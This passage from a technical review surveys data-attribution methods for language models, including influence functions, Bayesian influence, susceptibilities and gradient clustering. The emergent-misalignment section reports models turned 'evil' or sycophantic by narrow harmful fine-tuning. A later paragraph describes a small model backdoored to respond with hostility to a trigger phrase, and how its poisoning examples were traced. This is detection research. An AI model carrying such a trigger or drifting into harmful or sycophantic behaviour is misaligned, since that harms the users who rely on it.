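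In *LAYERIF*, Askari, Gupta and colleagues (2025) use layer terms to estimate how well trained each layer is. They count a whole transformer block, including its attention weights, as one layer. For each layer, they compute each training example's influence through that layer on the total loss over a validation set, then add up the positive scores across the training examples.

They used these totals to decide how many small add-on modules each layer of two language models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, should receive for fine-tuning, which improved accuracy by 1.61% over the best alternative. They also used the totals to decide how many weights to remove from each layer, which gave a 0.90% improvement.

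Their interpretation of the totals is inconsistent. They argue that a low total indicates a well-trained layer, but they also say they remove the most weights from layers with low totals to preserve the better-trained ones. The accuracy gains suggest that the totals are useful for allocating resources. They don't test whether the training examples changed each layer by the estimated amount.

### Neurons

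In an early experiment on toy language models, researchers recorded how training changed individual weights, instead of estimating influence on the finished model. They trained three-layer models on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. Recording only the total change for each batch had proved too noisy, so at each step they computed a separate gradient for each of the 20 texts in the batch. This showed how far each text had moved each weight. The record took up about 882 gigabytes, even without the weights that convert words to and from vectors.

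The researchers kept the 1,000 largest changes at each step, which covered about 0.13% of the weights. For each weight, they compared the words in the texts behind its large changes with the words in the whole training set. Words that were unusually common in those texts suggested what the neuron had learned. They then set the neuron's weights to zero and checked which next-word predictions changed.

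The clearest result was a third-layer neuron that the record linked to the word "war". The researchers looked at every position in a sample of the training data where the model predicted "war" with the neuron either intact or removed. Removing the neuron changed the prediction at 56% of these positions, typically to "war", which suggests that the neuron had been suppressing the word. Its activations on "war" looked much like those of neighbouring neurons, so the researchers could not have found it from activations alone.

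Other neurons gave weaker results. The record linked one neuron to "season", "league" and "game", but removing it changed only 13% to 14% of the predictions involving each word. Removing a neuron in the first layer changed predictions involving 330 words, only eight of which the record had linked to that neuron. On average, the record had linked neurons in one part of the third layer to 14% of the affected words, compared with 4% in another part of that layer and about 2% in the first layer.

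These changes actually happened during training, but a later step can reverse a large one. The cutoff also favours changes concentrated in a few weights. A change of length 1 in a single weight would stand out, but if the same length is spread evenly over 10,000 weights, each moves by only 0.01 and the cutoff might exclude them all. The researchers noted that they had looked only at individual neurons and left other directions for later work.

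### Attention heads

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced attention heads back to training texts and then retrained models to test the results. An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text. The paper studied previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, and induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B.

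Their method replaces the query's loss with a target function $f$, which measures how well the head does its job. It uses only the head's own parameters, $\theta_u$:

$$I_u(z) = -\,\nabla_{\theta_u} f^\top\, \hat H_u^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_u} L(z,\theta).$$

Here $\hat H_u$ is the EK-FAC estimate of the curvature within those parameters. A higher $f$ means the head performs its task better, so a text with a positive score strengthens the head.

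For a previous-token head, $f$ is the average share of attention that the head gives to the preceding token in random sequences. This share depends only on the query and key matrices, which determine where the head attends.

For an induction head, the researchers generate $M$ sequences in which a random block of tokens repeats. At each position $t$ where the current token has appeared before, let $y_t$ be the token that followed it last time. The target function is

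$$f_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_t r_t^{(m)} \cdot w_{y_t^{(m)}},$$

where $r_t$ is the head's output and $w_{y_t}$ is the vector that the model uses to convert its internal state into a score for the token $y_t$. The function is high when the head's output directly favours the token that would continue the repetition. The calculation includes all four of the head's weight matrices. It models the curvature between the query and key matrices, treats the other two separately, and adds the resulting scores.

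Chen and colleagues tested the method on four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. Scoring every training text would have taken too much computation, so they scored only the texts from the period in which each head forms. For the induction head in the smallest model, this period was steps 1,000 to 1,999, which included 1,024,000 texts. They then retrained the model in two ways, either ignoring the gradients of the 100,000 highest-scoring texts or inserting extra copies of those texts starting at step 900.

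Ignoring the texts slowed or weakened the head's formation, and adding copies sped it up. Doing the same with randomly chosen texts had little effect. Many of the top texts were highly repetitive, including XML files, computer code, LaTeX and meaningless strings of repeated characters.

They present these effects as curves over training and give exact sizes only for a follow-up experiment with synthetic texts. They took the 2,000 highest-scoring texts for the 14-million-parameter model and had a language model extract patterns from them and write programs to generate new texts, which they added to the training data. The table gives the induction score, which measures how much attention the head gives to the token that continues a repeated pattern. The last row uses patterns from the 160-million-parameter model's own top texts.

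| Model | Source of patterns | Score without synthetic texts | Score with synthetic texts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 14M | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| 31M | 14M | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| 70M | 14M | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| 160M | 14M | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |
| 160M | 160M | 0.508 | 0.521 | 2.6% |

Several checks support the method. Chen and colleagues compared the selected texts with a control group that contained the same repeated sequences of two and three tokens. The selected texts strengthened the head more, so the method finds more than simple repetition. They also tried a target function that measured only where the head attended, not what it copied, and the texts it selected were less effective. Finally, they measured the head's contribution by removing it and recording how far the correct token's score fell. This drop followed the same pattern as the induction score.

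The selected high-scoring texts affect how quickly the head develops, but the model can learn the same behaviour from the rest of the data. Models trained with and without these texts eventually reached similar induction scores, and the score also rose when the researchers ignored 95% of the texts while the head was forming. The claim that the selected texts are "necessary" for the head to develop is therefore too strong.

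The retraining also changed in-context learning, which Chen and colleagues measured as the improvement in the model's predictions later in a long text. In-context learning improved when induction heads formed faster and got worse when they formed more slowly. Chen and colleagues call this causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but acknowledge possible confounders. Adding repetitive texts could also improve in-context learning through other parts of the model.

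They also applied the method to OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The top texts again contained repeated structures, such as lists and tables. They did not test whether these texts affected the heads, because retraining models this large would have taken too much compute.

### Concepts

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replaced the query's loss with the strength of a concept in the model's activations. They argue that standard influence functions often return texts that share the query's wording, even when the user wants to understand a broader behaviour, such as giving harmful advice.

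They represent a concept as a direction $v$ in the activations of one layer. It may come from a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, or from a sparse autoencoder feature. If $a_\ell(x,\theta)$ is the layer's activation on a test input $x$, then the concept's strength is

$$f_v(x,\theta) = v \cdot a_\ell(x,\theta).$$

The estimated effect of giving a training example extra weight is

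$$I_v(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f_v(x,\theta)^\top H^{-1} g_z.$$

Kowal and colleagues write the formula without the minus sign. The direction $v$ is in activation space, but the chain rule converts it into the parameter-space direction $J_x^\top v$, where $J_x$ is the matrix of derivatives of the activation with respect to the parameters. Because $J_x$ depends on the test input, the same concept can correspond to different parameter directions on different inputs.

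The formula can distinguish training examples that have the same standard score. Examples A and B from earlier have gradients $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the curvatures along the two directions are 4 and 1. If the gradient of the concept's strength is $(0,-1)$, extra weight on B strengthens the concept at a rate of 1, while extra weight on A has no effect on it.

Kowal and colleagues also derived three faster methods:

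1. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix. The score then depends on $v$, the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation, and a matrix $M = J_x J_z^\top$ that connects the two inputs through the model's parameters.
2. Replace $M$ with the identity matrix as well. The score then measures whether the training loss pushes the activation along $v$.
3. Approximate that push by comparing the activation on the training answer with the activation on the model's own answer. Earlier researchers introduced this method as Projection Difference.

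A further simplification, Vector Filter, drops the model's own answer and measures only how strongly the training answer activates the concept. It is simple to compute but no longer involves gradients or curvature, so it can't show how training on the example would change the parameters.

### Comparing concept influence with standard influence

The main experiments used emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly in other situations. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on four datasets, which contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the training examples, removed the highest or lowest ranked, and retrained the models. A language model then rated the responses from 0 to 100 for how "evil" or sycophantic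 they were.

In experiments with Qwen on the "evil" trait, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Removing its top examples lowered the trait's rating more than removing those chosen by standard influence, and training on them raised it more. Fine-tuning on the full insecure code dataset gave a rating of only about 1, but training on just the most influential examples made it about ten times higher.

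The faster methods did well when the training data resembled the test questions. On the opinions and medical advice data, they beat standard influence for the "evil" trait, but on the maths data, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely. The ranking also varied with the model and trait. For sycophancy in Qwen, Projection Difference did best on opinions and medical advice. In Llama, the methods that used the concept direction beat standard influence for both traits, and Vector Filter often did well.

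Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence and 1,161 seconds with standard influence, not including the time to estimate the curvature. The approximations were much faster, with Projection Difference taking 142 seconds and Vector Filter taking 57.

Kowal and colleagues also tested the methods on OpenAssistant, a dataset of real conversations with a small proportion of toxic content. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on MTBench, a test of conversational ability, from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Vector Filter did best: fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that it ranked safest also gave an MTBench score of 67, with an "evil" rating of 0.8. Concept Influence did better than standard influence on subsets larger than 10% of the data and slightly worse on very small ones, although the latter difference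 was within the error bars.

These results support using concepts to filter data, but only partly support the claim that Concept Influence finds how training changed the model. Across the four misalignment datasets, the three concept-based methods' scores generally correlated more with one another than the faster methods' scores did with standard influence. The choice of concept therefore seems to affect the ranking strongly, even when the calculation leaves out the parameters.

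They also grouped the training examples by sparse autoencoder features to see what the most influential ones had in common. For one violent response, standard influence highlighted features about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence highlighted features about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The top feature's score was nearly 2,000 times higher with Concept Influence, but this ratio has little meaning because one method measures a change in loss and the other a change in activation. The features also came from a Gemma model, not the Qwen model they were studying, so they describe the texts rather than parts of Qwen.

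### Attributing a behaviour to a simpler model

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* addresses cases where researchers don't know which part of a model is responsible for a behaviour. It fits a linear model that uses 75 sparse autoencoder features to predict how likely Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is to refuse a request. For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, it takes one gradient step and estimates how the linear model's coefficients would change. They can change because the step alters the features or the probability of refusal. The linear model classifies only 64% to 70% of test prompts correctly, so its coefficients describe Llama's behaviour only roughly.

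As a test, they removed the examples that human reviewers judged to mainly affect unrelated features, then fine-tuned again. Accuracy on a test of refusals was 84.0%, compared with 79.5% after fine-tuning on all 200 examples and 85.0% before any fine-tuning. They used only one random seed and did not compare the result with removing the same number of examples at random.

### How the choice of parts affects the answer

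Restricting the influence formula to one part of a model estimates how that part would change if every other parameter stayed fixed. In the earlier example with connected layers, the first parameter would shift by $-\frac{1}{2}$ on its own, but by $-\frac{2}{3}$ if both parameters could adjust. The restricted formula also leaves out training examples that affect the part indirectly. Induction heads use information from previous-token heads in earlier layers, so a text can improve an induction head's performance by changing one of those earlier heads. Chen and colleagues recognise this problem, but argue that adding influence along the whole path would make it hard to tell which head a text had affected.

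Their experiments also suggest that some texts strengthen an ability that several heads share. In the smallest model, texts that scored highly for one induction head had scores about ten times higher for other induction heads than for most of the remaining heads. Adding or removing these texts also changed the other induction heads.

In the 160-million-parameter model, retraining reduced one head's induction score by 0.26 while other heads became stronger. A researcher who looked only at the weakened head could conclude that the data had damaged the model's induction ability, even if other heads had taken over its role. In the smallest model, scores changed by at most about 0.1 and mostly in the same direction, so choosing a single head may become less reliable as models grow.

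Choosing a concept also restricts which parameters can matter. An activation at one layer depends only on the parameters up to that layer, so its gradient with respect to every later parameter is zero. Kowal and colleagues measured their concepts at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 16 in Llama. If fine-tuning changed how later layers used the concept, their method would give those changes no weight.

A related problem arises when researchers treat sparse autoencoder features as parts of the model. Chen and colleagues propose measuring influence on a feature through the autoencoder's own weights. But these weights belong to a separate model, and the language model's training never changed them. For these features, they report lists of the highest-scoring texts, many of which match the feature's apparent topic. This shows that the method can find relevant texts, but not that those texts created the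 feature.

The formula also ranks training examples for any head, neuron or direction, even one chosen at random, so a convincing list of top examples is weak evidence that the chosen part matters. Retraining provides better evidence, but the conclusions it supports depend on what the researchers measure. Chen and colleagues measured the head itself, so they could show that the selected texts affected it. In their main experiments, Kowal and colleagues measured the model's responses, which showed that the selected examples affected behaviour but not that they did so through the chosen concept. The choice of measurement also matters for susceptibilities, which measure how components of a model respond to changes in its data.

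Another way to choose directions is to compare the model before and after training. Kowal and colleagues tried this on a 33-million-parameter model fine-tuned to give hostile responses whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. They used crosscoders, a type of sparse autoencoder that covers several layers, to find the features whose directions changed most during fine-tuning. They then used Concept Influence to rank the training examples for these features, without using knowledge of the trigger to select them.

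The best set of features found the examples that had taught the hostile behaviour with an average precision of about 0.95. Random guessing would reach about 0.5, because half of the examples were of this type. The model was very small and the trigger was obvious, but the result suggests that researchers can find useful directions without guessing in advance what the model has learned.

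## Susceptibilities: how components respond to each token

The influence estimates described so far use the gradient and curvature at a single setting of the weights. Researchers can instead sample many nearby settings and record how the losses on different examples rise and fall together, which avoids inverting a curvature matrix. They can also use sampling to measure how strongly an attention head responds to each token in a text.

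### Sampling nearby weights

The samples come from a probability distribution around the trained parameters $\hat\theta$, called the local posterior:

$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\left(-N R(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2\right).$$

Here $R$ is the average training loss. The number $N$ acts as the size of the training set, and a larger $N$ makes parameter values with a high loss less likely. The other term penalises distance from the trained parameters, with strength $\gamma$. Researchers choose both $N$ and $\gamma$.

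To draw samples, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts at $\hat\theta$ and repeats the step

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(N\,\nabla R_{\text{batch}}(\theta_t) + \gamma(\theta_t-\hat\theta)\Big) + \xi_t,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $R_{\text{batch}}$ is the average loss on a random batch, and $\xi_t$ is random noise. Without the noise, this would be ordinary training with a pull back toward the starting point. The noise makes the parameters wander through the low-loss region around $\hat\theta$. At each setting it keeps, the software computes the loss on every example of interest.

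Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use these samples to estimate influence. They ask how the average of some quantity $\phi(\theta)$, such as a query's loss, would change if a training example $z$ had more weight. Extra weight $\epsilon$ on $z$ multiplies the density by $\exp(-\epsilon L(z,\theta))$, so the new average is

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[\phi] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta)\,e^{-\epsilon L(z,\theta)}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\epsilon L(z,\theta)}\big]}.$$

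Differentiating at $\epsilon = 0$ gives the Bayesian influence function:

$$\text{BIF}(z,\phi) = -\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi L] - \mathbb{E}[\phi]\,\mathbb{E}[L]\big) = -\,\text{Cov}\big(\phi(\theta),\, L(z,\theta)\big).$$

If the losses on $z$ and the query tend to rise and fall together, their covariance is positive and the score is negative. As with the classical formula, a negative score means that giving $z$ more weight in training lowers the loss on the query.

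### The classical formula as a special case

A model is non-singular if its Hessian is invertible at the minimum. For such a model and a large $N$, the local posterior is close to a Gaussian with covariance matrix $(NH+\gamma I)^{-1}$. The samples spread further along flat directions. Approximating each loss by a straight line then gives

$$\text{BIF}(z,q) \approx -\,g_q^\top (NH+\gamma I)^{-1} g_z = -\frac{1}{N}\; g_q^\top \Big(H+\frac{\gamma}{N} I\Big)^{-1} g_z.$$

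This is the damped influence function divided by $N$, with damping $\lambda = \gamma/N$.

In the earlier example, the curvatures were 4 and 0.25, the training gradient was $(2, 0.5)$ and the query gradient was $(1, 1)$. With $N = 100$ and $\gamma = 25$, the samples have a variance of 0.00235 along the curved direction and 0.02 along the flat one. The covariance of the two losses is $2 \times 0.00235 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.0147$. Multiplying by $N$ gives 1.47, which equals the influence with a damping of 0.25.

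The next term in the approximation depends on whether the two losses curve upward along the same directions. It shrinks as $1/N^2$, so the classical term dominates when $N$ is large. The curvature term can be nonzero even when both gradients are zero. Extra weight on $z$ would then narrow the distribution and lower the query's average loss without moving the minimum. Part of a Bayesian score can therefore reflect the spread of the samples instead of a change in the trained model.

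Neural networks are singular, so the Gaussian approximation does not hold for them. The covariance is still well defined, and researchers can compute it for any differentiable model at any point in training. Using the covariance avoids the inverse that fails at degenerate minima, but researchers still have to choose a damping level, because only the penalty $\gamma$ limits how far the samples spread along a direction in which the loss is completely flat.

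### Accuracy and cost compared with EK-FAC

Kreer and colleagues tested the scores on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters. They retrained it on 100 random subsets of the data and measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. The Bayesian scores did slightly better than EK-FAC when the training examples came from a small pool and slightly worse when they came from a large one. Both methods consistently beat plain gradient dot products and TRAK, which uses compressed gradients. The correlations varied considerably with the random seed, and EK-FAC was about five times faster than the Bayesian method.

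Kreer and colleagues got worse results for a language model with 14 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The Bayesian scores had a correlation of 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for plain dot products. The standard deviations were all above 0.1, so the ranking is uncertain, but 0.110 was the best result from a wide search over sampler settings. They attribute the poor results to the difficulty of sampling from language models. They also sampled only the attention weights in their language model retraining test, which could have left out some of the influence.

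They then compared the speed and memory use of the two methods on larger models, using 400 training texts and 18 queries. For the largest models, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC and used the same amount of GPU memory. EK-FAC has to estimate the curvature before scoring anything, and for a model with 2.8 billion parameters that estimate took up 41 GiB of disk space. They did not retrain these models, so the comparison does not measure accuracy at this scale.

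The advantage shrinks as the number of examples grows. EK-FAC can reuse its curvature estimate for new queries, while the Bayesian method must compute the loss on every example at every draw. Kreer and colleagues used 2,000 draws for this comparison, so scoring each training text requires 2,000 passes through the model. This is practical for a few hundred texts but not for a whole pretraining dataset.

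For small sets of texts, the same passes also give the influence of every training token on every query token. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, for example, the losses on "She" and the French "elle" were strongly correlated, as were those on "3" and "three".

The sampler settings can affect the scores themselves as well as their accuracy. For the image classifier, Kreer and colleagues used $N = 200$ and $\gamma = 10{,}000$, which corresponds to damping of 50 in the Gaussian approximation, whereas they ran EK-FAC with damping of $10^{-8}$. In a separate comparison on photographs, the two methods sometimes gave opposite results about whether an example was helpful. For a photograph of a lemon, images of oranges were helpful according to the Bayesian scores and harmful according to EK-FAC. They suggest that both could be right, because oranges may help a model recognise fruit in general but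 make it harder to distinguish one fruit from another. They have not tested this explanation.

### Measuring the response of an attention head

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the covariance to study parts of a model. It uses the model's overall loss, which requires no guess about what a head does, whereas influence functions for a chosen head require a target function that measures how well the head does a particular job.

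Let $C$ be the weights of one head, and let $u$ be all the other weights, with trained values $\hat u$. The measured quantity is

$$\phi_C(\theta) = \delta(u-\hat u)\,\big[R(\theta)-R(\hat\theta)\big].$$

The delta function $\delta$ restricts the measurement to settings in which only the head's weights have changed. Baker and colleagues then ask how the average of $\phi_C$ would respond to a small shift in the data, such as adding more computer code. They call this response the susceptibility. For a single token $y$ that follows the text $x$, it is

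$$\chi_C(x,y) = -\,\text{Cov}\big(\phi_C(\theta),\; \ell_{xy}(\theta)-R(\theta)\big),$$

where $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token. The susceptibility to a whole dataset is the average over its tokens. If $\phi$ were the loss on a query instead, the same calculation would give the Bayesian influence function.

Suppose three samples of a head's weights raise the overall loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2. They change the loss on token A by 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and the loss on token B by 0, $-0.2$ and $-0.4$. The susceptibility is about $-0.013$ for A, which becomes harder to predict when the head is damaged, and $0.02$ for B, which becomes easier to predict.

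Baker and colleagues interpret a negative susceptibility as expression, meaning that the head helps predict the token, and a positive one as suppression, meaning that the head makes the token less likely. They first subtract each head's average across all tokens, so the sign shows whether the token's susceptibility is above or below that average.

Susceptibilities estimate how the head would respond to more weight on a token. A large susceptibility, like a large gradient at the trained parameters, is not evidence that the token shaped the head in training.

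### Patterns across tokens and heads

Baker and colleagues tested the method on a 3-million-parameter language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no multilayer perceptrons. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and made a table for each layer, with a row for every token and a column for every head.

They then applied principal component analysis, which approximates the table by a sum of patterns:

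$$\chi_C(x,y) \approx \sum_k a_k(x,y)\, b_k(C).$$

Here $\chi_C$ is the susceptibility after standardising each column. The score $a_k$ measures how strongly a token follows pattern $k$, and the loading $b_k$ measures how strongly a head does. The patterns are ordered by how much of the variation they explain.

| Principal component | Variation explained, lower layer | Variation explained, upper layer | Main interpretation |
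|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word boundaries |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Repeated sequences |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets |

All the heads had similar loadings on the first principal component. Susceptibilities tended to be negative for spaces and the starts of words, and positive for word endings, closing brackets and repeated sequences.

The second separated the heads by function. Earlier research on this model had identified two induction heads in the upper layer and three heads in the lower layer that supply them with information. All five had positive loadings, and all the other heads had negative ones. Repeated sequences had negative scores, so this pattern links the five heads with expression of those sequences and the other heads with suppression. The pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence, because in all four independently trained models the heads with positive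 loadings were the ones in that model's induction circuit.

The third was less clear. Five heads had positive loadings, including three that earlier experiments had linked to matching brackets. One of the others seemed to specialise in phrases made of a verb and a particle.

The analysis recovered the induction heads without using their known roles, but researchers needed the earlier work to recognise them. The second pattern also accounts for less than 2% of the variation. The much larger first pattern is positive for repeated sequences in every head, so even an induction head can have a positive total susceptibility to them. The sign rule would then imply that the head suppresses the sequences it is known to predict. The second pattern is therefore better evidence of a difference between heads than of what each head does on its own.

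Principal components are also dense. Nearly every token has a nonzero score and nearly every head a nonzero loading on each one, so describing a token's effects takes a mixture of all the components. The components must be orthogonal, though the model's own mechanisms need not be. The method decomposes influence without making it sparse, and it does not identify directions within a head's weights, because each head has only one number per token.

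The sampling adds further uncertainty. Baker and colleagues report that the effect of sampler settings on susceptibilities is poorly understood. They also need a separate set of samples for every head. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extends the approach to the Pythia models, using clusters of tokens from 780,000 token sequences. It warns that its findings may not apply to other architectures or training data.

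### How influence changes during training

Because the Bayesian formula does not require the model to be at a minimum of the loss, researchers can apply it to checkpoints throughout training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) argues that influence should change when a model moves from one solution to another.

Suppose the distribution is split between two regions of parameter space, with probability $\pi$ for one and $1-\pi$ for the other. Let $\Delta_z$ and $\Delta_q$ be the differences in the average losses of a training example and a query between the two regions. The covariance of their losses is then

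$$\text{Cov}(L_z,L_q) = \text{average covariance within the regions} + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_z\,\Delta_q.$$

The last term is largest when $\pi = 0.5$, halfway through the transition. If the losses on both examples fall by 1, the term adds 0.25 to the covariance when $\pi = 0.5$ and 0.09 when $\pi = 0.1$. If one loss falls and the other rises, the term is negative and can make a helpful example harmful.

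Lee and colleagues tested this on a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight plants and animals. While the network was learning to distinguish animals from plants, the example "dog" helped it learn "sparrow". Later, while it was learning to distinguish mammals from birds, "dog" hindered it from learning "sparrow".

Retraining without each example gave a similar pattern over time. The researchers displayed results from the sampler settings that best matched the retraining, so the comparison favours the method. But in a further test, they removed examples for short periods, and the effect was largest at the predicted peak. The damped classical formula also showed the changes, so they do not depend on the Bayesian method.

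In the Pythia language models, the influence of repeated sequences on one another began to grow after about 128 training steps, and weakened after roughly 30,000 more. Opening and closing brackets had a helpful influence on each other very early in training but a harmful one later. Lee and colleagues also gave repeated sequences more weight during training. Induction heads formed faster when this extra weight was added as the heads began to form than when it was added earlier. This supports the decision by Chen and colleagues to trace each head to texts from the period in which it formed.

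A score for the finished model can therefore miss an example's earlier effect, and when scores are summed across training, a helpful period can cancel out a harmful one. The theory is less certain than these observations. It treats training as gradually updating a probability distribution, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the link to ordinary training is unproven. A large $\gamma$ could also keep all the samples in one region, and the estimate would then miss the term that is supposed to produce the peak.

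### The loss kernel

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, use the covariance to measure how similarly a model treats any two inputs, whether or not they were in the training data:

$$K(z,z') = \text{Cov}\big(L(z,\theta),\,L(z',\theta)\big).$$

They prove that the covariance is zero if two tasks use entirely separate weights. The local posterior then splits into two independent distributions, one for each set of weights, so the losses on the two tasks are independent.

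In a small transformer trained on addition and division modulo 97, covariances between the two tasks were close to zero, while those within each task were much larger, and the inputs formed separate clusters. The tasks may still share weights, because in the Gaussian approximation the covariance is also zero if the two gradients lie along different eigenvectors of the curvature, even when both eigenvectors involve every weight.

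In a larger test, Adam and colleagues compared 10,000 photographs using an ImageNet classifier, which took three hours on four A100 GPUs. Images with correlated losses often belonged to related categories, such as different kinds of dog. The result depended strongly on $\gamma$, with the most similar images tending to share colours at low values and categories at higher ones. The results were more stable at high values, but this does not show that categories are the right description of what the model learned.

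The labels can also produce misleading similarities. Noise in the output layer's weights can raise or lower the loss on every image with the same label at once. Adam and colleagues could recover the labels perfectly after ten sampling steps on an untrained model. They excluded pairs with the same label when they mapped the images.

The variance of a single example's loss can also help identify mislabelled data. In one experiment with a classifier trained on data that included 1,000 mislabelled images, the average variance was 2.138 for those images and 1.112 for the rest. Ranking images by variance identified the mislabelled ones with an AUC of 95.8%. In the Gaussian approximation, this variance is proportional to the example's damped self-influence, the kind of score that Schioppa and colleagues used to find wrong labels.

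## Grouping examples by the similarity of their gradients

Researchers can also compare per-example gradients without estimating curvature or choosing part of the model in advance. If a model uses the same weights to predict two tokens, a small change to those weights should affect both predictions, so the two gradients should point in similar directions. Grouping examples by gradient similarity might reveal skills that researchers had not thought to look for.

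### Quanta Discovery from Gradients

An early method of this kind came from research into why a language model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows, even though some abilities appear suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that models learn discrete skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not. It also suggests that models learn the most frequently useful quanta first.

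They also assume that these frequencies follow a power law, so that the $k$-th most common quantum helps with a share $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ of all tokens. If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it, the excess loss after learning $n$ quanta is

$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} p_k \;\propto\; n^{-\alpha}.$$

The average loss then falls smoothly, although the loss on each token drops all at once.

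To look for quanta in a real model, Michaud and colleagues developed Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG):

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each token with respect to the attention and multilayer perceptron weights, and scale it to length one.
2. Stack the $n$ scaled gradients as the rows of a matrix $B$. The entries of $BB^\top$ are the cosines of the angles between pairs of gradients.
3. Convert each cosine $c$ to an angular similarity between 0 and 1. The usual formula, $1-\arccos(c)/\pi$, gives 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0.5 for perpendicular ones.
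4. Apply spectral clustering. This treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network, uses the network's leading eigenvectors to give each token a short list of coordinates, and groups the tokens with K-means.

They applied QDG to the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. From the test set of The Pile, a large text collection, they chose 10,000 tokens that the model predicted with a probability of more than about 90%. A model that predicts a token well must have some mechanism for doing so, and they thought these tokens were more likely to depend on a single quantum. They left out tokens that the model could copy from earlier in the same text, because QDG had trouble grouping them.

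Many of the 400 clusters, but not all, reflected a coherent behaviour. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually for a shared reason. One more abstract cluster contained continuations of numerical sequences, where the correct token varied. In a separate model trained on simple children's stories, one cluster contained commas after phrases about time, and another contained nouns that the story had mentioned earlier.

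Michaud and colleagues judged the clusters by reading them, so the results do not measure how often QDG finds a real skill. Their theory predicted that a log-log plot of cluster size against rank would have a slope of about $-1.08$. They measured $-1.24$, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more. But when they tested QDG on an artificial task with 500 known subtasks, the measured slope was about $-1.1$ and the true one was $-1.4$. Examples from the same subtask did have more similar gradients on average, so the test supports the use of gradient similarity more than it supports the slope estimate.

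QDG measures sensitivity, and the tokens came from text that was not used for training. It also discards the gradients' size by scaling them, and it does not correct for curvature. QDG would treat training examples A and B from the earlier example as unrelated because their gradients were at right angles, even though they had the same influence on a query.

### Predictions that need several skills

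Michaud and colleagues call a prediction monogenic if it depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on several. They took the terms from genetics, where some traits depend on a single gene and others on many. QDG assigns each token to exactly one cluster, which assumes that every prediction is monogenic. Michaud and colleagues describe this assumption as "likely unrealistic".

Three gradients of length one show what goes wrong:

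$$g_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad g_2 = (0,\,1), \qquad g_3 = (0.71,\,0.71).$$

Suppose three training examples have gradients $g_1 = (1,0)$, $g_2 = (0,1)$ and $g_3 = (0.71, 0.71)$. The first two gradients are orthogonal, and $g_3$ has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of them. With two clusters, the third example has to join one of the others, and the grouping hides its equal similarity to the remaining one. With three clusters, each example is alone and the grouping hides both similarities. A code with two components, $d_1 = (1,0)$ and $d_2 = (0,1)$, represents $g_3$ exactly as $0.71\,d_1 + 0.71\,d_2$.

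Such cases seem to be common in language models. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. For some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one size, but more often it fell gradually over several sizes. They interpret the gradual improvements as polygenic, meaning that several learned skills each lower the loss on the token. However, they had only one training run for each size, so some sharp drops could be noise, and they acknowledge that learning may not be discrete at all.

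*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) gives more direct evidence. It applied versions of QDG to Pythia-70M, then used sparse autoencoder features to trace how the model made the predictions in each cluster. Two clusters that each seemed to represent one mechanism combined several. In a cluster about continuing sequences, the model used both general features for finding the next item and features that detected repeated patterns such as "A3 … A" and copied information from the "3". In a cluster where the model predicted the word "to", some features responded to words that can take an infinitive, while another responded to the objects of verbs and prepositions.

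Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, studied the problem using 32 artificial tasks whose required skills they knew. Each task combined a calculation unique to it with one that other tasks shared. In the example they highlight, the loss fell to a plateau when the network learned the unique calculation, and fell again when it learned the shared one. They also argue that quanta can depend on one another, so the order in which a network learns skills depends on how often each is useful and how hard it is to learn given those already learned. A polygenic example can therefore belong with different groups of examples at different stages of training.

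### How groups of examples correspond to directions

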